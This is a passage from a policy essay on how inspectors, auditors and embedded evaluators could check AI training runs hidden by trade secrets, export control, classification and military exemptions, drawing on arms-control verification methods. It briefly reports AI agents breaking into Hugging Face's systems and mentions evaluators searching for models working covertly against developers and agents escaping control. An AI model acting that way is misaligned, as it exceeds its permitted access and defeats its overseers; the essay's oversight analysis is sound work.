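Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Its AI Office can demand documents and information, evaluate a model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. RUSI contrasts these powers, which rest on published law, with the American review, whose threshold is classified.

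The Act requires developers to document their training methods and techniques, their main design choices, and what they designed the model to optimize for. That last item comes close to covering Larch's reward rule. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can also request access to source code. A company that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

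Suppose Larch sells its accounting model in Germany and the AI Office asks for the reward file. If the file is an ordinary trade secret, Larch can hand it over, and the Act requires the officials who read it to keep it confidential. If the US government has placed the file under export control, Larch has to get a license before sharing it. If an agency has classified the file, Larch commits a crime by sharing it and risks a European fine if it refuses. Larch could avoid both penalties by leaving the European market, but then the AI Office would lose its authority over the model, and European inspectors would know less than before.

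The AI Office could still test the model that Larch sells in Europe. Its access to anything more would be uncertain even without American secrecy. RUSI notes that laboratories are wary of opening up to the AI Office because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice for model developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term.

American states will face a similar obstacle. Illinois will require outside audits of frontier developers from 2028. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, analyzed early drafts of the Illinois and Michigan bills, which would require a developer to hire a "reputable third-party auditor" at least once a year, mainly to check whether it followed its own safety protocol. Hattingh doubts that auditors picked by the developer would have the interest or expertise to contest its redactions.

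Export control would complicate such an audit but not stop it, because the audit firm could send citizens and permanent residents. Classification could leave a gap in the audit. An auditor without a clearance might examine everything Larch does except a training run that a defense agency paid for, and then truthfully report that Larch followed its protocol in all the work he saw. California's registry of qualified auditors would not solve this problem, because a state cannot give anyone access to federal secrets.

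California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly concerns what the public learns. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but they may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer can redact for national security on its own judgment, even if no agency has classified the information.

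Hattingh wants states to override a trade-secret claim when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and to let attorneys general contest doubtful claims. But his draft clause would still let companies redact the same passage on national-security grounds. If a state adopted the clause, a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing would have a new reason to call it a security matter.

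A state could reduce that temptation by asking the developer which federal agency classified the passage and when. A developer relying on its own judgment would have to admit it, and the attorney general could then contest the redaction. This would fail if the agency had classified its own involvement, but that should be much rarer.

States that go to court could also lose access to evidence. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta called that summer's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems, one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A case like this may depend on internal training records. If those records held military secrets, the federal government could invoke the state-secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United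 States v. Reynolds* (1953), and ask the judge to keep them out of evidence, even if it is not a party to the lawsuit.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

The most promising recent experiment in outside inspection relies on confidentiality agreements alone. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a laboratory with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

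In November OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase. OpenAI said they could receive model checkpoints (saved copies of a model), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and could talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needed. Outsiders usually got much less before. Since GPT-4, OpenAI had let outside groups test early checkpoints, from which they could learn how a model behaved but little about how the company had trained it.

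METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will search training data and records of flagged behavior for signs that models could work covertly against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

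Inspectors enforcing a tool-only rule would need much the same material. An evaluator with the source code and training data for a reinforcement-learning run could tell whether the developer was training an agent. The four organizations, however, are not checking for a forbidden kind of training, because OpenAI openly builds agents and has asked them whether those agents are safe.

Export control would split these teams by nationality. Apollo started in London, and AI research groups commonly employ people from many countries. A team could assign its citizens and permanent residents to the controlled code and give the others different work, but it would lose much of the others' expertise. Hiring only citizens would also be legally risky, because US discrimination law generally forbids employers from using export rules to justify this.

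If an agency classified an OpenAI training run, OpenAI's arrangement with its evaluators would probably end for that run. Its agreements with them cannot authorize it to show them classified material, so each evaluator would need the agency's approval.

A subtler danger is that the evaluators would never learn about the classified run. OpenAI decides what access each evaluation needs, so METR could examine the largest run it knew of, find nothing wrong and honestly say so while another part of the company trained a model for a defense project. Embedded evaluators could guard against this by publishing the share of the company's training computation they could examine. An agency might object to publishing even that figure, but readers would learn from a refusal that something lay outside the evaluation.

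The White House Accord will soon add another kind of outsider, the external auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that signatories agreed to monitor models during training and after deployment. On December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said the companies would each hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The announcement did not address clearances or foreign staff. An administration that cares about both secrecy and outside audits will have to settle both questions, and the auditors' first contracts would be a sensible place to start.

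### What a cleared inspector may say afterward

Outside evaluators already accept limits on what they publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the page, so readers could allow for the possibility that OpenAI had influenced the text. METR could also, in principle, have withdrawn and said that it had no report to publish.

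An inspector who reads classified files takes on a duty of secrecy with no end date, and she may have to submit later articles, talks and memoirs for review if they draw on what she saw. Under *Snepp*, the government can enforce this review requirement even when the writing contains no secrets. The reviewers usually work for the agency whose program she inspected. They are supposed to remove only classified information, but she would have to go to court to contest a deletion, and judges tend to defer to agencies on what would harm national security.

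If she concludes that Larch broke the tool-only rule, she could send a full report to the agency and a shorter one to cleared congressional staff. The public might learn only that Larch "did not meet one requirement", and could not tell from that whether Larch had trained an office agent or filed a form late.

Members of Congress do not need clearances, but agencies share the most sensitive information with only a few of them. For some special access programs, the Defense Secretary can limit reporting to the senior members of the defense committees. State legislators have no comparable right to classified information. The Illinois lawmakers who wrote the audit requirement might learn only that an auditor could not finish his work.

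Classification would also leave whistleblowers with fewer officials to report to. SB 53 protects employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. A state law cannot authorize anyone to give classified information to a state official, so a Larch engineer who worked on the Pentagon's run would have to use federal channels, such as an inspector general. A 1998 statute also lets employees and contractors of intelligence agencies take complaints to Congress, but the complaint normally goes through the inspector general and the head of the agency first.

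Officials can block that route. In 2019 the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld from Congress a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the statute's definition of an "urgent concern". Congress got the complaint only because the inspector general had told the intelligence committees that it existed. An engineer who reported a forbidden training run would depend on officials in the same posts, and they might work for the agency that had ordered the run.

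An inspector also depends on the government for a clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outside reviewers should not normally second-guess a denial. Later rules forbid agencies to use clearance decisions to punish whistleblowers, but the executive branch hears most appeals itself. If METR lost OpenAI as a client, it could still work with Anthropic, but a firm that inspects only classified training could no longer do any inspections if its staff lost their clearances.

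The administration has already used its powers against a company in a dispute about AI policy. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho describe how the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. One court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another that lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its systems. An inspection firm would be much smaller than Anthropic and less able to pay for years of litigation, so it might soften a finding without being asked to.

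### Vetting as an alternative

Secret work can still be inspected. Cleared outsiders already inspect some of the most secret places in the United States. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to check safety at the Energy Department's nuclear-weapons sites. Its staff hold clearances and visit classified plants, and the board publishes recommendations that the Energy Secretary must respond to. A similar board for AI training could read classified reward code and publish its findings with the sensitive parts removed.

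A body like the board also needs strong support from Congress. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order that narrowed the board's access to sites and staff, and Congress amended the law the following year to protect that access. An AI inspectorate that rested only on an executive order or a voluntary accord could not count on similar protection.

Allies also share secrets. American and British agencies have exchanged intercepted communications under a formal agreement since 1946, and a 1958 treaty lets the two countries exchange nuclear-weapon design information. The EU and the United States have had an agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 2007. Washington could therefore let a cleared AISI scientist read Larch's file without a new legal instrument. But these agreements mainly govern how a partner protects what it receives, so Washington would still have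 to choose to share the file. Britain would also normally need American consent before passing the information to anyone else, so AISI could not simply give its findings to the AI Office in Brussels.

Mid-sized countries could try to make access more dependable by negotiating guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A paper publicized by the University of Surrey recommends this in response to the June shutdown. A guarantee for training methods would be harder to win than one for finished models, but it could start with a few named inspectors.

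Case-by-case vetting of individuals could replace much of the blanket exclusion. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that laboratories can safely keep hiring the best foreign researchers if they vet people according to risk. Their argument also applies to inspectors. A spy could do more damage as an inspector than as an employee, because an inspector may see the methods of several competing companies. But there would be far fewer inspectors than employees, so the government could vet each one more carefully.

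Under export control, the Commerce Department could apply this approach now. It could license named evaluators to read listed code for a particular inspection, much as Secretary Lutnick exempted approved organizations in June. It could also attach conditions, such as reading the code only on Larch's premises. The Brazilian engineer in Boston and the scientist from AISI could both get such a license.

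Politics may push the other way. Mint reports that Amy Kremer, who chairs the advocacy group Humans First, warned that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information. The same article describes the case of the Saudi engineer charged with hiding a recorder at OpenAI, but a rule aimed only at people on visas would have missed him. His case supports vetting individuals whatever their immigration status, though vetting also misses people.

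Vetting works less well for classified methods. Agencies could sponsor clearances for more citizens at independent evaluators, but background investigations often take months, and permanent residents would still need a special exception. Vetting also doesn't change what an inspector may publish. Even if the government trusts her to keep its secret, the public can't check her conclusions.

### Inspectors from an international body

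An international inspectorate would have the hardest time getting access, and the United States opposes creating one. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a leading role for AISI and a "single set of global principles and standards". In his own address, Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Mint reports.

Washington has been more willing to talk to Beijing directly. After Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced on September 25 a channel for reporting AI incidents and what it calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Neither side has to open a laboratory to report an incident, but the dialogue could still matter for inspection because the two governments could use it to discuss what evidence each would accept from the other.

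Vetting would do little to help either country's inspectors gain access. A Chinese inspector would be a foreign person under US export rules, and no American agency would give a serving Chinese official access to Secret files about AI. Beijing would presumably treat American inspectors the same way, since it reportedly discourages its researchers from traveling to the United States. A treaty that both countries joined would therefore need inspectors who could confirm that a training run followed the rule without reading the code.

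## Can a government exempt its own AI agents from inspection?

A government can exempt its own AI from inspection by law, and European governments have done so twice. Neither text bans autonomous agents, but anyone drafting a rule that allows AI only as a tool would probably borrow from them.

### Exemptions already in AI law

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it also covers a private company working for an army. It extends to systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The wording is the same in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act as of July 27, 2026, and AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the text as adopted.

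The drafters gave their reasons in the Act's preamble (*Recital 24*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). The EU treaty leaves national security to each member state, and the drafters thought international law was the better framework for judging lethal force. The preamble also covers systems with both military and civilian uses. The table applies those rules to Larch, the fictional developer, and adds the Act's separate rule on research.

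| What happens | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Larch sells an agent only to a defense ministry | No |
| Larch sells the same agent to the ministry and to accounting firms | Yes, though the ministry's own military use stays exempt |
| Larch sells an accounting system to firms, and an army adopts it | Yes for the firms, no for the army, even if the army modifies the system |
| A ministry lends its exempt agent to a tax office | Yes for the new use, and the tax office has to make sure the agent complies |
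| Larch trains an agent and releases it to nobody | Generally no, while the work counts as research or development |

In the last row, Larch might come under the Act if it started using its unreleased agent to keep its own books in the EU. The Act treats a company that supplies a system "for own use" there as putting it into service.

The EU AI Act's military exemption mentions only AI systems, but its exemptions for scientific research and pre-release development mention "AI systems or AI models". On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model to a defense ministry would still have to give the AI Office its documentation on training methods. The ministry could reply that the Act also says it does not affect member states' powers over national security, and a court would have to choose between the two readings.

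The exclusion for development would weaken a tool-only rule more than the military exclusion would. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* confirms that research, development and prototyping before release fall outside the Act. That makes sense in a law about products, but a developer breaks a tool-only rule during training. If lawmakers copied the exclusion, inspectors would have nothing to check until the agent was finished.

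The military exemption may also be broader than EU law allows. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) cites a 2020 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activities. A law that also exempts private contractors arguably conflicts with that ruling. According to the article, officials will also struggle to separate national security, which the Act exempts, from public security, which it covers, because terrorism and cyberattacks can belong to both and intelligence agencies increasingly work with the police. Suppliers that serve both markets will probably need two versions of a system, the article argues, and a purely military version would probably not often be profitable.

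The civilian and exempt versions of an agent would still share most of their training recipe. An inspector of the civilian version would want to see the shared code, and the government could claim that the code is secret. Because the Act covers the civilian version, the exemption would not support that claim, but classifying the code might.

The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization separate from the EU, used looser wording in its convention on AI. A country that joins does not have to apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", but it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions when it uses this exemption. The convention does not cover national defense. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy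 or the rule of law.

The convention's exemption for activities "related to" national security is much broader than the AI Act's exemption for systems used "exclusively for" it. If a tax authority and an intelligence service shared one agent, the AI Act would cover the tax authority's use, but a state could argue that the whole project was related to national security and leave it out of the convention. The exemptions also overlap. An EU text on joining the convention, available on EU Monitor, names the AI Act as the main law the EU will use to implement it, so the convention is unlikely to fill gaps in the Act.

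European defense companies are already developing and deploying AI under the AI Act's exemption, according to Tech Policy Press' *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*. The European Commission and national authorities are supposed to enforce the exemption's limits, but national authorities may be reluctant to enforce them against their own defense ministries.

### What the Pentagon is known to be doing

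In the United States, classification already keeps military AI out of most inspectors' reach, so no AI statute has to exempt it. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing an unnamed defense official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* explains that models could already read secret material and answer questions about it, for example to analyze targets in Iran, but did not learn from it. Training would put the contents of surveillance reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

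The Pentagon would pair a copy of a company's model with classified data inside a data center accredited for secret work. It would keep ownership of the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only rarely. Officials planned to try the process first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. The Pentagon did not comment, according to the report excerpted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*.

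No public report since then appears to have confirmed that the training has begun, but the department has been acquiring what it would need. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Oracle, to deploy AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. In July the cloud company CoreWeave and the contractor Leidos planned to run CoreWeave's AI cloud inside accredited secret facilities for intelligence and defense agencies, according to *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026). The same chips could train models or run them.

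Less is public about agents. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 includes a project called Agent Network, which would build agents to help plan and run military operations, and another for office agents. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained in September of being unable to build agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. But a Navy photograph with the article, dated July, shows the platform's task force teaching sailors in Hawaii to build them. GenAI.mil is unclassified, so neither detail reveals much about the secret networks. The public evidence indicates that the department wants agents and is preparing to train on secret data, but it does not establish that anyone has trained agents on such data.

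### Who outside the department reviews the work?

President Trump set the current rules on June 5 in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum. The new memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use of AI and lets agencies develop AI internally when commercial products don't suit a mission. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities and a test range, and gave officials 90 days to issue a classified annex.

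The memo requires the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to write standard test methods, at suitable levels of classification, and send them to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director for review. Both work for the president. They would examine the test methods, but the public text doesn't require them to inspect any particular training run.

Two former officials assess the arrangement in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasts it with the Biden administration's approach, which routed voluntary tests of frontier models through a civilian standards body. Testing now takes place within the national-security agencies. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change and thinks it right that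 human commanders answer for the AI they use, but he doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy as written. A harsher assessment from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses the administration of paying lip service to constitutional rights.

Congress can still investigate classified programs it knows about and cut their funding. Its defense and intelligence committees oversee these programs, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has cleared staff who examine secret weapons projects. But no public rule requires anyone outside the executive branch to look at the tasks or reward code before a classified training run begins.

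### How an exemption defeats a tool-only rule

Suppose a tool-only rule exempts national-security work, and the regulator orders Larch to stop training its accounting model in the simulated office. Larch then signs a contract with a defense agency for an agent that will do the accounting for military bases. It moves the office tasks and the reward code into an accredited data center, where the same engineers, now with clearances, continue the same training. When the inspector returns to Larch, she finds only a model that answers accounting questions.

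The agency might keep the trained agent, but the engineers would remember how they built it. Public accounts of the Pentagon's plan specify who owns the data but not who would own an improved method. If Larch owned it, Larch could wait for the rule to lapse or sell the method to another exempt customer. Only companies that worked for the military would have experience building agents, which would give their competitors a reason to seek similar contracts.

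If the exemption covered whatever an agency had classified, it would also cover material classified by mistake. ExecutiveGov reports that in an August 2026 notice, the Air Force blamed outdated procedures for high error rates and frequent overclassification. A single official, possibly working from an outdated guide, could exempt Larch's project by marking it Secret.

The existing federal review would probably miss the project as well. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* points out that testing under Executive Order 14409 applies only to models that developers plan to release outside the company. The think tank estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of public ones. An agent built for one agency's private use could stay hidden for much longer.

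Exemptions would weaken an international agreement more, because a rival government has to guess what an exempt site is doing. Suppose the United States and China both adopt the rule and both exempt their armed forces. Chinese analysts identify an American site with 100,000 chips that no inspector may enter. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and the site uses 35 percent of that capacity. The analysts want to know how quickly the site could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold in the 2025 American rule on model weights.

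100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (3.5 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 1.43 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 165 days

The site could complete two such runs a year. With chips three times as fast, each run would take 55 days. A run ten times larger would take about four and a half years on the original chips, so the answer depends heavily on how large frontier runs have become.

Larch could also pretrain a model under inspection, declare it a tool, and send a copy to the exempt site for the last stage, agentic training. If that stage needed a tenth as much computing as the whole run, the site could finish it in about 17 days.

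From outside, the analysts could see buildings, power lines and cooling equipment, and perhaps estimate the number of chips, but they could not tell whether the chips were training an agent or answering soldiers' questions. Checks based on compute logs work only if few chip-hours remain unexplained, and this site would leave up to 876 million unexplained each year. A cautious Chinese government would plan for an American agent and might start building its own.

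Something similar happened with biological weapons, which a 1972 convention banned without providing for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program anyway. Ken Alibek, a former senior manager of the program, later wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in December 1991 and finding no weapons program. His memoir is one defector's account, and Soviet leaders had other motives. But secrecy on both sides made it easy for scientists to believe their work was a necessary response.

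### Precedents for refusing inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member request a "challenge" inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may protect sensitive equipment but may not refuse the inspection. The 1998 law that implements the treaty in the United States nevertheless allows the president to deny an inspection if he determines that it may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples from American sites to laboratories abroad.

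A president who used this power to refuse a valid request would probably put the country in breach of the treaty, and none is publicly known to have done so. International inspectors monitored the destruction of the declared American stockpile, which ended in 2023. The power has therefore done little direct harm to verification. But it weakens the American position if Washington ever demands entry to a suspicious site abroad, because the other government can claim the same right. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The American law may have contributed a little to that, but governments also worried about retaliatory requests and about revealing their intelligence sources.

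The United States wrote a similar exclusion into its Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a type of agreement that gives the agency's inspectors wider access to a country's nuclear sites and information. The US protocol, in force since 2009, excludes access to "activities with direct national security significance" and to the locations and information associated with them.

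The American exemption for national security sites did little harm to verification. The IAEA's main task is to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons do not build them, and the United States is already known to have them. Washington accepted inspections of its civilian industry largely to show other countries that inspections were not a commercial handicap. But if a tool-only treaty bound every member equally, a secret American agent program would be exactly what the other members wanted inspectors to find.

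Refusal to accept inspection did the most damage in biological arms control. From 1995, members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, site visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that it would not catch violators and would put biodefense secrets and companies' confidential information at risk. The talks collapsed, and the convention still had no inspectorate in 2025.

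The technical objection was reasonable. The equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a small laboratory is easy to hide. But members ended up with even weaker checks than the draft offered. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had run secret biodefense projects, one of which built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials called the work defensive and legal, but other governments had no inspectors who could confirm this.

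The same AI chips can be used for permitted and forbidden training, just as the same equipment can make vaccines or germ weapons. But large training runs need large sites that satellites can see. If a government refused AI inspections, its rivals would therefore still know more than they did about germ laboratories, though not enough to tell whether it was training a tool or an agent.

### A board with access to secret sites

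The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is the best evidence that an outsider can oversee secret work. It is a cleared civilian body that checks safety at American nuclear-weapons plants. Its founding law gives it no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, but it may see any weapons information it needs to judge whether a plant is safe. The Board stations inspectors at major sites but cannot fine anyone or issue orders, so it depends on its published recommendations.

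In May 2018, the Energy Department narrowed that access with Order 140.1. The order defined protecting the public as protecting people outside a site's boundary, which left out the workers inside. It also excluded many lower-hazard facilities and let officials withhold documents about decisions still under discussion. The Board objected that the order contradicted its statute and complained that officials had shut its staff out of safety deliberations at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and dismantle warheads.

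The amendment Congress passed in December 2019 gives the Board a right to "prompt and unfettered access" to the sites, people and information it considers necessary. Officials may now refuse access only to people who lack a clearance or a need for the information. For the 19 months before the amendment, the department that the Board was supposed to check largely decided what the Board could see.

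If Congress created a similar board for AI, the statute would have to spell out the board's right of access from the start, including access to undeclared training runs. Even then, the board would reassure Americans more than foreigners. The Chinese government would have little reason to trust a board whose members the American president appoints.

### The case for exemptions

Governments have good reasons to limit inspection of military AI. A model trained on surveillance reports might repeat them during a test, so even an evaluator who never saw the training data could learn secrets. The task environments would reveal which operations the military was preparing for.

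Officials also fear giving outsiders control over weapons. The White House memo directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The memo followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. An inspector who could halt a military training run would have similar power without answering to voters or a commander.

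There is also a political argument for an exemption, since many governments might reject a tool-only rule that bound their armed forces. EU member states had sought a similar exemption in other legislation before they obtained Article 2(3) in the last stage of negotiations. A rule limited to commercial developers would still cover most of the companies able to build general agents, so someone who mainly fears misuse by criminals or careless firms could reasonably accept the compromise.

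Exempting a government's own agents makes much less sense to someone who fears that agents will escape human control. An agent is no easier to control because a defense agency ordered it, and a military agent would be more likely to have access to weapons and sensitive networks. Making commanders accountable gives them a reason to be careful, but it doesn't let the public or a rival know that the agent exists. The security arguments therefore justify secrecy about data and missions much better than they justify freedom to train agents.

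### Narrower exemptions

The narrowest exemption would cover how the military uses AI but not the training of agents. An army could keep its missions and data secret and use any permitted tool, while training agents would remain illegal everywhere. This would preserve most of the rule, but the Pentagon already plans to use agents and would be unlikely to accept it.

A government that insisted on training some agents without inspection could accept a limit on the computing power used. Nuclear safeguards offer a useful model. A country without nuclear weapons may exempt nuclear material from inspection to fuel a submarine, but only while the material is used for that purpose. The country must tell the IAEA the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, though it need not reveal classified details of the submarine. Australia and Brazil have been negotiating the first such arrangements.

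States could declare exempt chips in the same way. If a treaty allowed only 10,000 exempt chips of the kind in the earlier example, the 165-day run would take about four and a half years. This limit would keep a secret site from quickly training a new frontier model. It would do less to stop Larch's method of bringing in an almost finished model, because an agentic stage a tenth the size of that run would take only 165 days. The treaty would also have to control which models entered the site.

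Regular reports would help a cleared board enforce the limit. The America First Policy Institute suggests that companies might report to the government every month on their best unreleased models, including test scores and the computing power used to run them. The institute is concerned with what companies hide from the government, but an exempt government site could send the same figures to the board.

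Exemptions could also expire. The White House memo already uses this approach for contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. They must personally report each waiver in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. An exemption for a single training run could likewise require a named official, an end date and a written justification. Congress would have to add its own committees to the recipients, since otherwise the executive branch would be reporting only to itself. Nguyen wants Congress to put the memo's accountability mechanisms into defense and intelligence legislation and to pay for independent evaluation. The same bills could include a requirement to report exempt training runs.

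## Can secret training be checked without revealing the method?

Arms inspectors have worked on this problem for decades because what they had to check was often secret. Governments don't let foreigners measure their warheads and keep the results, but their treaty partners still want evidence of compliance. Researchers who want to verify AI training have borrowed heavily from the inspectors' methods.

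### Covering part of a secret site

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover even sites that the host never declared, as the Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes. The host can protect its secrets through managed access, which lets it remove papers, cover equipment with shrouds and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to choose a set number of buildings to enter instead of entering them all, and in exceptional cases it may admit only some inspectors to a room. Under the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, only specially designated inspectors may take part in challenge inspections.

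In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The inspectors must assess in their report how much access the host gave and whether it was enough to do their job, so there will be a record if the host hides too much.

Chemical samples get similar treatment. The host may limit the analysis to checking for particular listed chemicals, and the inspectors' instruments can run in a mode that reports only matches with a library of those chemicals. The inspectors find out whether a plant has made a nerve agent without learning the formula of a company's new pesticide.

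Members have tried the procedure only in exercises, but nuclear inspectors have used similar arrangements in real inspections. IAEA inspectors make short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls of commercial enrichment plants, where operators may cover parts that would reveal the machines' design.

Larch, a fictional developer, could use managed access for its 40-line reward file by covering the six lines that stop the model from deleting invoices and showing the other 34, including the rule that gives zero to any attempt in which the model asks for help. The inspector would see what the training rewarded, and Larch would have to find some way to show that the covered lines were harmless. But if an agency has classified the whole file, an uncleared inspector cannot read even those 34 lines.

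### A green light instead of a measurement

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed such devices under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The two governments wanted international inspection of plutonium from dismantled weapons, but the shape, mass and exact composition of the pieces were classified.

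In the designs, detectors picked up neutrons and gamma rays from a sealed container, a computer inside a shielded box analyzed them, and lights on the outside turned green or red. Green lights meant that the container held plutonium with a mix of isotopes typical of weapons and a mass above an agreed threshold. The inspector never saw the underlying readings, which a specialist could have used to work out the composition. The engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, and the parties found no technical obstacle they considered insurmountable, but neither government ever put its weapons plutonium under the scheme.

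Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could help verify disarmament without learning how to build a bomb. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear power and British specialists playing inspectors who followed a mock warhead, containing a radioactive cobalt source, through a simulated dismantlement. The teams also jointly designed an information barrier with simple electronics that each side could examine. It tested for the gamma rays of weapons-grade plutonium and lit a green or red lamp to show the result. The project produced a working prototype and published procedures, but no treaty has used them on a real warhead.

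Both projects had to deal with the inspector's fear that the host had rigged the box to show green and the host's fear that the inspector had rigged it to store what it measured. The host will not let the inspector take away a box that has been near a real weapon, so one answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector pick at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle.

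### A test that never records the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test in which no device holds the secret measurement. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a claim is true without learning anything else.

*ZKPs* (2020) describes a version that uses film. The host wants to prove that one warhead matches another that both sides accept as genuine. Before the test, the host exposes two films to the inverse of the genuine warhead's image and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides which box goes behind which warhead, and a beam then passes through each warhead onto the film behind it. If the warheads match, each beam adds a positive image to a negative one and both films come out flat gray.

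A host with a fake warhead could prepare one film to suit the fake, but it would have to guess where the inspector would put that film, and it would be right half the time. Over ten rounds with fresh films, it would go undetected about one time in a thousand (½¹⁰ = 1/1,024).

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that confirmed key parts of the proposal with neutrons and non-electronic detectors. The test objects were arrangements of metal cubes, not weapon parts. A later team tried a variant that compares isotopes as well as shape, described in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019). In that design, the inspector can at most infer the combined mass and isotopes of the warhead and a filter that disguises it. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams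 and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a complete measuring chain built without any digital logic or programmable part, which leaves far fewer places to hide a means of cheating.

Earlier arms treaties limited missiles and bombers partly because their drafters had no reliable way to check that a country had dismantled the warheads. Methods for verifying warheads are still laboratory work, and they depend on knowing that the first warhead, which serves as the template, is genuine. According to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017), the value of every measurement "hinges on the authenticity of the template".

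Comparison with a template will not answer most of an AI inspector's questions, because training runs are not near copies of each other the way warheads of the same type are. It could work for software. A cleared panel might approve Larch's program for training tools once, and Larch could then prove that each later run used an identical copy. Larch would still have to prove what tasks and data it fed into the program.

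### Fixing the record before anyone checks it

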